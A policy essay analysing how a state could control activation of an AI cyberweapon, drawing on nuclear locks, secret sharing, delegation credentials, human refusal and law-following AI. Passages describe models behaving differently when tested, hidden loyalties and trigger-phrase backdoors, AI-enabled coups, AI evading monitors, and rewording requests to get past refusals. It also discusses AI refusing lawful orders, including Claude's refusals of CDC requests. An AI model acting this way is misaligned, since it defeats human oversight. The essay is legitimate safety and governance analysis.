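The GAO recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon test weapons repeatedly as they develop, partly with digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to a real object. The Pentagon could do that for an aircraft it owns, but to keep a twin of B's grid up to date, A would have to keep collecting data from inside B's network. More data would make the test more accurate, but each visit would give B another chance to notice.

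The AI may also behave differently in a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models broke rules less often when their reasoning showed they believed they were being tested. The AI might easily recognise a replica without real customers, weather or staff as a test.

A can reduce some of these problems. The approvers' own engineers could test the system on many different replicas, each with some unknown detail changed, and see how often the blackout spreads. The tests could include people who play B's operators and try to restore power by hand. Some questions require tests on real equipment. In 2007 the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that opened and closed its circuit breakers out of step with the grid, which showed that software alone could cause lasting physical damage.

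The engineers should then report a range of outcomes, with their reasons for trusting the map of B's grid and the date of its latest information. If the attack blacks out three regions in even a small share of the plausible replicas, A's lawyers should assess an attack on three regions as well. A test can give the approvers good grounds to refuse, but a result that favors going ahead is at most as reliable as the map.

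## Keys and locks that enforce the decision

If state A's approvers vote against the blackout, the technical director and the intelligence chief can still carry it out, because they have the model and the access. The vote stops them only if the system also needs something the approvers hold. Nuclear planners have worked on a similar problem since about 1960, using coded locks on the weapons and a rule that nobody handles them alone.

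### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. The United States developed PALs largely because of concerns about its allies' access to the weapons. Around 1960, American inspectors at a German airfield found a nuclear-armed aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine to stop him from taking off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

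The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records John F. Kennedy's decision to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those with American forces. According to the National Security Archive, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed person might try to fire one. Like state A's leader, Kennedy had authority over weapons that were in other people's custody.

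The earliest locks had three-digit combinations. Someone trying a new combination every ten seconds could get through all 1,000 in under three hours. Later electronic locks took six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. Engineers worried even more that someone would bypass the lock than guess its code, so they buried it deep inside the weapon and designed the weapon to become unusable if anyone tampered with it.

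Official descriptions of these locks are fairly modest. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes PALs as devices that "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts". A delay helps when guards are on their way, but it helps much less against someone who has taken a copy of a file home and can work on it for years. The department's *Nuclear Surety* adds that not every weapon system has every control. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, the American defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL, 12 years after Kennedy's order.

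The best-known story about these codes is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that from 1962 to 1977 the Air Force set the code for its strategic missiles to eight zeros. The Pentagon told Congress that it had never used such a code, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). A 1973 manual for the Minuteman missile does say that crews should normally leave the eight code switches at zero, but that might have been only the resting position. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused PALs with a separate kind of use control. If Blair was right about the zeros, any crew could have opened the lock, whether or not it was a PAL. State A's approvers should therefore check both that the system has a lock and how the staff set it.

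A PAL also does little once someone has entered the code. American safeguards concentrate on the time before the president authorises a strike, and War on the Rocks warns that unauthorised launch becomes a greater danger after a first limited strike. Even if ground staff unlock the PALs on a bomber's weapons before take-off, the crew still needs a code from outside to use the bombs.

### Two people and a code from outside

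The American two-person rule requires at least two cleared people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. According to the Department of Defense, each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

At a Minuteman launch centre, two officers compare the code in an order with one in a safe that neither can open alone. They then turn two keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre must also turn its keys. The missile also needs a launch code sent from outside, so the officers can't launch it on their own.

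NATO divided custody in a similar way. An allied unit received its mission from a NATO commander, while the American unit guarding the bomb received permission from American commanders to hand it over. According to the 1996 manual, the guards kept the bomb until a valid order had come through both channels. State A could copy this by having the technical director and the intelligence chief each wait for a separate code from the approvers.

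A Department of Defense directive bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access, which covers secrets about how someone might defeat a weapon's controls, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Likewise, in state A, the engineers who designed the lock shouldn't work in the unit that stores the system.

Under the two-person rule, crews check whether an order is genuine but have no role in judging whether it is wise. The rule can fail if both people are corrupt, or if one has stopped paying attention after years of quiet shifts.

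### What a lock on software can protect

State A's equivalent of a locked warhead would be an encrypted copy of the model's weights. The file is useless without the key, and with good encryption, guessing the key would take until long after the attack had ceased to matter. But the weights have to be decrypted to run, and an administrator of the computer running them might then copy them, bypassing the lock.

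Some processors can reduce this risk by keeping the decrypted data in a protected area that the computer's administrator can't normally read. They also produce a signed report containing a fingerprint of the loaded software. A key service compares this fingerprint with the approved version's and releases the key only if they match. If someone has retrained the model or swapped its tools since the legal review, the fingerprints won't match and the file stays encrypted.

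Such chips are on sale, but they don't fully protect against a dishonest custodian. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the computer's memory. This kind of attack needs physical access to the machine, which state A's technical director has. A should therefore put the machine in a room that nobody may enter alone, and a different institution should control the door.

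The model also has to stay on A's own hardware. If A's spies installed a complete working copy inside B's grid operator, it would run on B's computers, which have none of these checks, and the attack could go ahead without the locked copy. Keeping the model on A's hardware means more traffic between A and B, which makes B more likely to notice.

The foothold in B's grid is harder to replace than the model, so it should have the strongest lock. Encrypting the model's weights is therefore less important than it first appears.

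That means locking up the stolen passwords. A can't make B's passwords expire or limit what they open, since B's computers will accept them from anyone, but it can keep them on a gateway, a separate computer that every command to B must pass through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes such a design, called SUDP, in which a custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user has approved the operation, and carries it out without giving the credentials to the AI agent. In state A, an institution outside the intelligence service should run the gateway. The AI may still steal new passwords once it is inside B's network, so the gateway must also be its only route into that network.

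### Splitting a key so that two of three people can rebuild it

A person who holds the whole key can start the attack alone. Giving two people half each is a poor solution, because someone with half of a 12-digit code needs at most a million guesses to find the rest, rather than a trillion for the whole code, and if either half is lost, so is the key.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves the line's direction open. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0, and each keyholder receives one other point on it.

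A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which works like a clock with the numbers 0 to 10. After 10 comes 0 again, so 13 becomes 2 and 18 becomes 7. Suppose the secret key is 7. A computer picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}$$

| Keyholder | *x* | 7 + 3*x* | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Opposition legislator | 2 | 13 | 2 |
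| Retired judge | 3 | 16 | 5 |

If the minister and the legislator combine their shares, they can work back to *x* = 0. The line changes by *f*(2) − *f*(1) with each step, so one step back from the minister's point is

$$f(0) = f(1) - \big(f(2) - f(1)\big) = 2 \times 10 - 2 = 18 \equiv 7 \pmod{11}$$

The legislator and the judge can do it without the minister. Two steps back from the legislator's point gives 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, which is also 7 on this clock.

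The minister can learn nothing about the key from her share alone. She knows only that the key plus the slope equals 10. The key could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to 10 with a slope of 0. Each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the computer was equally likely to pick any slope, so her chance of guessing the key is still 1 in 11. A real key has dozens of digits, so she would have no realistic chance of guessing it. Replacing the line with a curve that takes three points to determine makes the rule require three people, and larger groups work the same way.

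State A can also use this to enforce a rule that requires the leader and two of the three others. The computer picks a random number, such as 4, and subtracts it from 7 to get 3. It gives the leader the 4 and shares out the 3 among the others in the same way as before. To rebuild the key, two of the others must combine their shares to recover the 3, and the leader must add the 4.

The method assumes that whoever creates the key and deals out the shares doesn't keep a copy. In state A that person would probably be the technical director, so the keyholders' own engineers should check the equipment and watch it generate the key. The basic method also doesn't detect false shares. If the legislator hands over 3 instead of 2, the calculation gives 17, or 6, and the pair learn only that their key doesn't work. More elaborate versions let the other keyholders check each share.

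### Consent to one attack, or to any

Suppose the approvers agree to cut one feeder line that supplies an air defence headquarters, and release their shares of the key. If the rebuilt key decrypts a general model, the technical director can then use that model for attacks the approvers never agreed to, such as one on another region or on A's own parliament.

The approvers should therefore consent to a precise written order that states the scope and the versions of the model and tools. Each approver signs a digital fingerprint of the order, which changes if anyone alters a single character of the text, so an order with a new target needs new signatures. The protected hardware releases the weights only for the approved version, and the gateway passes on only commands that fit the order.

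*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed design of this kind, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which attaches machine-readable legal instruments to AI systems. When a person approves a request, a component outside the AI carries out only the exact act that the person approved. For military use, commanders could designate a class of attack for which several officers must agree. Each officer's component would release its share of a credential only after its own check had passed, so one compromised component couldn't authorise force.

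It is hard to decide how precise the order should be. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission for one path to a goal need not cover another. If state A's order listed every command in advance, the system would stop at the first event the order hadn't anticipated. If it said only "cut power to the headquarters", the system could go through the contractor that also serves a foreign hospital network. A workable order would name the equipment the AI may change, the networks it may pass through and those it must avoid, and leave the individual steps to the AI.

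The gateway can enforce such limits only if they are written in terms that software can check. It can check that a command goes to breaker 14, but not whether breaker 14 feeds the headquarters or a dialysis clinic. If A's map of B's grid has the wrong label, the attack will cut power to the wrong building even though every signature is valid.

### Credentials that shrink as agents pass them on

The AI may split the attack among several agents, with one directing and others studying the network or sending commands. If every agent has full permissions, a fault in any of them could endanger everything the order covers. Several designs from 2026 therefore make each credential narrower than the one it came from.

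*DelegateGuard* (2026) states the rule mathematically. An agent with a "parent" grant may create a "child" grant only if the child's purpose, data, operations and destinations all lie within the parent's. With *O* for the permitted operations, *S* for the destinations and *d* for the number of further hand-overs allowed, part of the rule is

$$O_{child} \subseteq O_{parent}, \qquad S_{child} \subseteq S_{parent}, \qquad d_{child} < d_{parent}$$

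Suppose A's directing agent may read from and send commands to feeder lines 12 and 13, and may pass authority on once. It can let a helper read from line 12, but the helper can't pass that permission on. If the agent tries to add line 40, the software rejects the grant before the helper starts work.

*AgentCap* (2026) treats any request for wider authority as invalid, so no official or program has to decide whether to refuse it. Each agent signs the grants it passes on. Before accepting a credential, the software checks every link back to the original grant to confirm that the signature is valid, the authority has not been widened, and the grant has not been withdrawn. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), the original grant can require approval from several people.

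Ordinary commercial systems don't yet do most of this. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that existing token standards can record who passed authority to whom, but don't calculate and enforce a narrower scope at each step. They also don't restrict combinations of permitted acts, which could be the larger problem for a grid attack. Suppose the order lets the directing agent cut at most 200 megawatts, and that agent gives each of ten helpers the same limit. No helper exceeds the directing agent's limit, but together they could cut 2,000 megawatts.

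*Bounded Agents* handles combined actions by keeping a shared history and budget for the whole session. According to Zhou and Zhang, its guarantee assumes that the software decides on requests one at a time, so state A would have to make its helpers queue their requests. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named two main unsolved problems, limiting combined actions and enforcing permissions while agents run.

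Attack systems also can't rely on the target to check authority, a problem these designs weren't made for. In a business network, the receiving service can reject an agent without a valid credential, and AULA depends heavily on banks and other participants doing so. But B's grid operator won't check whether state A's leader approved a command, so all the checking has to happen on A's side before the command leaves.

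The parts of this scheme are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coded locks and two-person crews for nuclear weapons | Militaries have used them for decades |
| Encryption, secret sharing and multi-party approval of sensitive computer operations | Commercial products offer them |
| Hardware that releases a key only to approved software | On sale, with known physical attacks |
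| Token standards that record delegation | In use, mostly with broad permissions |
| Credentials that narrow at every hand-over | Mainly research designs for AI agents, with little evidence of use in real organisations |
| AULA's approval of force by several officers | On paper |

*InterSAGE* (2026) compares several of the narrowing designs, including a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. In some designs, software interprets rules at every step, while in others it only checks signatures and compares lists of permissions. The second, simpler method would suit state A, because the approvers' engineers could inspect it more easily.

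AULA is at an early stage. Blycha and colleagues report that a version is running in simulation on a supercomputer, but they have not published the results. They have left the details of delegated credentials to a later paper and have not yet specified one of AULA's two main protocols. They cite tests of a related idea, in which fixed rules outside a model controlled its answers to questions about public policy. The rules improved all four models tested, but the tests covered single answers, not agents that take actions. No public evidence shows that any military uses a complete system of this kind for cyberattacks.

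### Ways around the lock

**Someone may have kept a copy made before encryption.** Engineers worked with readable weights while building the model, and one forgotten backup makes the lock on the official copy pointless. Nobody can prove that no such backup exists, but encrypting the model from the start of training reduces the number of people who could have one. Anyone using a stray copy would still need B's passwords, which the gateway holds. Blycha and colleagues concede a similar limit for AULA, which can't stop someone from running a published model on hardware outside the system.

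After the minister and the legislator combine their shares, the computer they used holds the full key. If the technical director saved a copy, the director can later unlock the system alone, despite the 2-of-3 rule. State A can reduce this danger by rebuilding the key only inside protected hardware, then encrypting the system again under a new key. It could also use a threshold signature, in which each holder approves the order with a share and nobody assembles the full signing key. Some PALs accept a training code that gives a realistic response without unlocking the weapon, and State A's crews should rehearse with something similar.

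A leader who can't rebuild the key may still be able to order the technical director to remove the lock or build a second system without one. Encryption can't prevent this, because state A owns the computers and employs the engineers. The rule that protects the key should also cover any change to the lock, and the body that runs the gateway should answer to someone other than the leader. A leader with enough power could override these safeguards too, but that would take longer and involve more people, some of whom might object or tell others.

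**A lost keyholder.** With a 2-of-3 rule, the other two can still act if one keyholder dies. If two are unavailable, the attack can't go ahead, which is usually acceptable for a planned blackout. Spare shares for deputies help with illness, but each one is another share that could be stolen. When an official leaves, the computer can issue new shares by drawing a new line through the same secret. With a slope of 5, the new shares are 1, 6 and 0. The minister's old 10 combined with the legislator's new 6 gives 14, or 3, which is the wrong key. But two old shares still give the right key, so A must destroy the old shares or change the key itself.

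**Coercion.** Secret sharing works the same way whether a keyholder is willing or coerced. A faction that wants the key must control enough keyholders at the same time, so the keyholders should live in different places, work for different institutions and have different bodyguards. A threatened keyholder could hand over a false share, and the basic method would not reveal who had lied. A better precaution is a separate duress code that freezes the system and alerts the other keyholders without the person making the threat noticing. It would also let one timid or bribed keyholder freeze a legitimate operation, but the others could then meet, find out why and agree to unlock it.

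## Refusal by officers, operators and the AI itself

A leader who has every key still needs engineers to keep state A's model running, operators to refresh the stolen passwords, and somebody to change the permission from read to write. Any of them can refuse, with or without a lock or a committee. But this check requires people in those jobs, which an AI system makes less likely.

### When a subordinate must disobey

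Soldiers must obey lawful orders. An American court may infer that an order was lawful, so anyone who disobeys takes a personal risk. The inference doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Similarly, under the International Criminal Court's statute, someone who commits a war crime can't use superior orders as a defense if they knew the order was unlawful or if it was "manifestly unlawful".

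Few of the people working on state A's blackout would have a clear duty to refuse. A technician sees an instruction to open breaker 14, but not who will lose power. Even if the attack breaches the UN Charter, she isn't guilty of the crime of aggression, because the International Criminal Court's statute limits that crime to people who control or direct a state's political or military action. She has a clear duty to refuse only if she can see that the order is criminal, for example because the target file lists a hospital.

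She can also ask for the order in writing, work slowly, resign, or report what she has seen. Delay is probably the safest for her, and it could prevent the attack if the access may be gone by Friday. Resigning keeps her out of the attack but leaves the job to a successor who may have fewer doubts.

Refusing can also end a career. In November 2025 six members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds said in a video that service members can refuse illegal orders, which is settled law. President Trump accused them of seditious behaviour.

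### Seoul, December 2024

The best recent evidence about refusal comes from South Korea. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, and a military decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demanded it, so it mattered whether they could meet. Police and troops went to the building. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it a few hours later.

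Several officials slowed him down, according to their later testimony:

- Colonel Kim Moon-sang, at the command that defends the capital, held up permission for special forces helicopters to fly over Seoul because the request didn't explain their purpose. They arrived about 40 minutes late.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, from the same command, received an order to go in and bring out the lawmakers. He told the troops who were following him to wait on the far side of a bridge.
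- Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, said Yoon had telephoned him and told him to help round people up. He didn't do it, and he told lawmakers about the call within days.

Others went along with the president, at least for a while. The army chief issued the decree, police blocked the gates, and special forces broke windows to enter the building. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag members out, and that he had not carried out the order because it was unlawful. One of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak had passed the order on. Few officers openly defied the president, but many hesitated while crowds and Assembly staff blocked the way. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited the citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

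Forethought thinks the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. That is plausible, but the soldiers in Seoul could see whom they were supposed to drag out, and a secret operation abroad is harder to judge. In November 2025 prosecutors charged Yoon with having sent drones over Pyongyang two months before he declared martial law, to provoke a North Korean response that would justify the declaration. He denied the charge. If it is true, the foreign part of the plan went ahead, though the domestic part later stalled, and the drone crews may never have known what their flights were for. State A's technicians might not know what their work was for either.

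### What automation takes away

Each job that the AI takes over removes a chance for someone to refuse. Suppose an attack needs active help from several people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. With 40 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. With five people it is 77%, and with two it is 90%. These figures are only an illustration, because real refusals influence each other and a leader can replace a single objector.

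An AI may also lack the reasons people have for refusing. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that are loyal to their users and will break the law when doing so serves those users. Such a system doesn't fear prison and won't testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, and its user may be able to erase its memory. By contrast, much of what the public knows about Yoon's orders comes from the people who received them.

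*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) expresses doubt that sanctions on AI agents would deter them, because their motivations may be very different from ours. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that few of the scholars at the workshop disputed that liability is a weaker deterrent for a government's AI agents than for its human ones.

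### How AI could help a small group seize power

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might withhold their help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a few people could do without everyone else if AI surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. The systems of April 2025 were far below that level.

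In one scenario, a head of state openly asks for military AI that obeys him, which sounds reasonable because he is the commander-in-chief. Its developers train it to follow both him and the law, but don't settle which comes first. In a crisis, the military deploys it without resolving this. Once such systems have replaced enough soldiers, nobody is left to resist an illegal order. That may not require replacing many soldiers, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

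The head of an AI company could replace his researchers with AI that obeys him, and tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass this loyalty on until one of them was running military systems. Researchers have already trained models to hide their true goals, though Forethought considers the deception so far basic and easy to detect. Such deception could become harder to detect if the company's AI is much better than the auditors'.

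Rising costs or a government takeover could leave one project far ahead of the rest, with only a few people allowed to use its best models. Those people could use the models to hack into the military's systems, develop weapons in secret or get much better political advice than their opponents. They would also be well placed to secretly make the next model loyal to themselves.

The argument rests on scenarios and the history of ordinary coups because nobody has yet staged a coup with AI. Robots replacing soldiers still seems distant, but the hacking threat looks much closer than it did in April 2025, given how models have since performed on AISI's simulated networks.

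### A foreign weapon used at home

State A's system can't patrol a street or run a ministry, so nobody could stage a whole coup with it, but a plotter might need it for only one task at the right hour. In Seoul, soldiers cut the power to part of the Assembly's basement for about five minutes soon after the vote, according to footage that opposition members released. A blackout across the capital two hours earlier might have delayed the vote and cut off the live broadcasts that were bringing people into the streets.

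Forethought describes another possibility, in which a head of state attacks his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. A's leader could blame B quite convincingly, since B would be an obvious suspect.

Turning the system on A would be easiest if both countries' grids used the same makes of control equipment. It would also require access to A's grid, which could be easier to get than access to B's. A's intelligence service spent years breaking into B's grid operator, but A's defensive staff may already have network maps and test accounts for A's own operator. A should keep those accounts away from the attack unit. The gateway should also reject every address inside A, regardless of the order.

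If this system never questions an order, it will obey whoever controls it, so nobody would have to train it to be loyal to the leader. A hidden loyalty is a more serious worry. The technical director could train the model to ignore its limits whenever it reads a certain phrase, and the fingerprint check wouldn't catch this if the flaw was already in the model when the approvers accepted it.

### Candidate rules and wider authority

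Forethought suggests rules that companies and governments could put into laws, contracts and model specifications, which are documents describing how a model should behave. It is openly unsure which of them would work best. Several apply to military or cyber systems:

| Candidate rule | What it could mean in state A |
|---|---|
| Military AI obeys the law and refuses orders to break it | The system won't run without an order from the head of government |
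| No one person controls enough military AI for a coup. Orders go through several officers or need several approvals, perhaps with a court veto | The leader can't activate the system alone |
| Fully autonomous weapons never fire on citizens at home (a tentative suggestion) | No target inside A is allowed, even in an emergency |
| Several independent AI projects supply military systems | A hidden loyalty in one model doesn't reach every system |
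| Powerful hacking models go first to people protecting critical systems | A's own grid operator can fix its weaknesses before the attack unit gets the model |
| Several people, with AI help, monitor and review offensive hacking | People outside the attack unit read its logs |

The last rule is there because it may be hard to train a model to help with defence but not attack, since both begin with finding weaknesses. Forethought also wants strong evidence that the AI can't break into the monitoring system, which is a real danger when the AI is an expert hacker. The rule about defenders has a drawback for A. If A's grid operator reports a flaw to a manufacturer that also supplies B, the repair could close A's route into B's grid.

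Forethought also proposes spreading authority through independent boards inside AI companies, contracts that let both a company and a government veto dangerous uses, and agreements between countries. Auditors and representatives of all the main parties would get access to powerful models, or at least be able to monitor how others use them. State A could do some of this without revealing its foothold. For example, the opposition's engineers could test the model on a replica while the passwords for B's grid stayed on the gateway.

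A leader could try to abolish these safeguards. Forethought replies that this would mean taking power away from people who can resist, and that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity. That seems right about opportunists, but it is less reassuring about a determined leader with a loyal majority in parliament.

### An AI that refuses unlawful orders

The first rule in the table is the idea behind law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes work such as government should be loyal to their users only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Earlier writers mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Modern models can read and reason about laws directly, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose training them to follow the law in general.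 Core criminal and constitutional law would matter most, and an agent could take some legal risks or consult a lawyer in hard cases. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify beforehand that an agent will obey the law even when someone instructs it not to.

Some orders would be easy to recognise as unlawful. *Law-Following AI* describes a fictional president who, facing defeat in 2032, secretly orders military cyber agents to kill her rival. They hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. State A's order to black out B's grid is harder to judge, partly because A must first choose which laws the system should follow. Breaking into the grid almost certainly violates B's criminal law, so a system that obeyed every country's laws could never carry out the attack. A could start with its own rule that only the head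 of government may order the attack, and add the law of armed conflict. Applying the UN Charter is more difficult, because governments disagree about which cyber operations count as force. But if A leaves the Charter out, the system might accept an attack that A's own foreign ministry considers illegal.

The system also needs accurate information to decide whether to refuse. It can check a signature, an expiry date and a list of targets, which would be enough to refuse the technical director and the intelligence chief if they tried to start the attack without an order. It can't easily check whether B attacked first, or whether an air defence headquarters is where A's map puts it, because that information comes from the people who want the attack. Once inside B's network, though, it may find information they don't have. If it finds a record showing that line 12 also feeds a dialysis clinic,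 it should stop and ask.

Models don't refuse reliably enough for A to depend on refusal alone. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that the training techniques meant to keep models within set rules frequently failed in the leading models of 2025. A determined insider can also keep rewording a refused request. If each wording had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeded would be 88%. Someone who got around the locks could retrain the model to stop refusing.

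Someone must also decide what happens after a refusal. Forethought discusses the similar problem of how AI should interpret unclear rules. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, that person gains too much power. If it always defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, someone may find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing the rules on very many unusual cases. The 2025 workshop also discussed having AI predict what a court would decide, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that designers would still have to choose how literally the AI reads a law.

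In state A, the leader shouldn't be able to overrule a refusal on their own, since the system is checking the leader's order. The approvers could overrule one if the retired judge agreed and they gave written reasons. A planned blackout leaves time for this. Nobody should be able to overrule the ban on targets inside A.

### The case against a weapon that judges its orders

Suppose B is firing missiles at A's cities, and A orders its system to cut power to the radars that guide them. The order is lawful and urgent. The system finds some homes on the same power line, can't tell how many people live there, and refuses. A commander could replace a human officer who made that mistake, but every copy of the model might make the same mistake at once. The commander may also be unable to reach the system, because, as Blycha and colleagues point out, a military system may have to operate without communications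 and faster than a commander can intervene. If B's weapons follow orders without refusing, refusals by A's system could help B win.

Both sides can also deceive the system. If B knows that A's system avoids hospitals, B could protect its bases by adding a fictitious clinic to the records of every line that supplies them. A's leader could get past the safeguard by feeding the system false evidence that B attacked first. Forethought itself warns that military leaders might use AI to write justifications that persuade the system.

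The most important objection to refusal by the AI is democratic, since voters chose A's leader but not the engineers who trained the model. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) observes that an AI which refuses an instruction disobeys its user, though not necessarily its developers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes a related point, that developers' idea of harmlessness can interfere with a commercial agent's loyalty to its user. When a weapon refuses a general's lawful order, its developers, who may work for a private company, have in effect overruled the general.

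*Law-Following AI* offers a partial answer, arguing that a system that follows democratically made law is more legitimate than one that follows its developers' moral views, and that courts can settle disputes about what the law means. But courts rarely rule on secret attacks in advance, so whoever decides how the system interprets an unclear law has power over elected officials.

A system that can refuse might also make people less careful. If the technicians assume it would have rejected an unlawful order, they may stop asking questions themselves.

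These objections are strong when a weapon must respond to an attack or an order's legality is in doubt. They are much weaker when the system refuses only to run without a valid order or to attack its own country. State A could enforce those two limits with simple software outside the model. For anything else that looks unlawful, the model could pause and ask the approvers, who could decide in advance how long it should wait during a war. People would still make the final legal judgement, but the AI couldn't stop an unlawful attack that the leader and the approvers all supported.

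### Staff who see an unlawful activation coming

A technician who notices someone preparing an unlawful attack needs a safe way to report it. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation, in case other kinds of transparency fail. Its later policy paper calls in particular for reforms that would let whistleblowers in national security work talk to Congress.

American intelligence staff already have a legal route to Congress, but it can take three weeks, which is far too long if the attack could start tonight. An employee can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

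Officials can also stall the procedure. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine past the seven-day deadline, and Justice Department lawyers backed him, concluding that it wasn't an urgent concern. The legal definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about policy. In a country with the same rule, a technician could report that the blackout had no valid order, but not that it was unwise.

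Going to the press is riskier and may not stop anything. In 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on members of the UN Security Council before the invasion of Iraq. The war went ahead. Prosecutors charged her under Britain's Official Secrets Act, which has no public-interest defence, but later dropped the case. A leak about state A's system would probably also reveal the foothold to B.

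State A would do better with an independent official who has the necessary clearance, is always on call and can freeze an activation for 24 hours while the approvers investigate. The law should protect contractors as well as employees, and stop managers from withdrawing someone's security clearance as punishment. A bribed or resentful employee might use the freeze to delay a lawful attack, so the approvers should be able to lift it early.

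It would be difficult to keep the technician's identity secret. If only a dozen people know about the system, the leader can probably guess who reported it, and automation makes that group smaller. Forethought suggests that AI systems should alert independent overseers when someone asks for help with a coup. State A's gateway could likewise report any attempt to start the system without a valid order, so that no employee would have to take the blame. But the gateway would not detect a leader who signs a valid order and lies to the approvers about the reason for it. Exposing that lie would take someone who had heard the real reason and was willing to report it.

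## Companies that supply or hold the system

State A may have bought the model it wants to send into B's grid. The company that supplied it might be able to withhold it, limit it or switch it off, which would give someone outside the government a say in activation, and possibly a veto. The company's influence depends mainly on where the model runs.

### What a supplier can still do on a classified network

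A company that runs a model on its own servers can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what customers ask for, change the model or close a customer's account. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit had stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

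Much less of this remains once a government runs the model on a classified network. The clearest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The order describes Claude Gov, a version for national security users that the Pentagon has had since March 2025.

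| Means of control | On the company's own servers | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company can look for breaches | The terms still apply, but the company can't see breaches |
| Trained refusals | Part of the model | Still part of the model |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read, and can't intervene |
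| Hosting | The company or its cloud partner can cut off access | The government and its contractors control access |
| Updates | The company can replace the model | The company can offer a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test first |
| Withdrawal of service | The customer loses the model | The delivered copy keeps working |

Much of this rests on Anthropic's own testimony, but the government offered nothing to rebut it.

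Trained refusals remain in a copy of a model because they are part of its weights. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. A military unit with a fixed copy would have no quick way around a refusal during an operation unless it kept a second model ready.

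Anthropic's contract terms might not have prevented a blackout. By January 2026, its usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations. The policy still banned "lethal autonomous warfare", and a lawyer could argue that the ban covers an AI that decides for itself how to cause a blackout likely to kill patients. But Anthropic could not have enforced that reading, because it couldn't see what the model was doing.

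### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

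On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to the military and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

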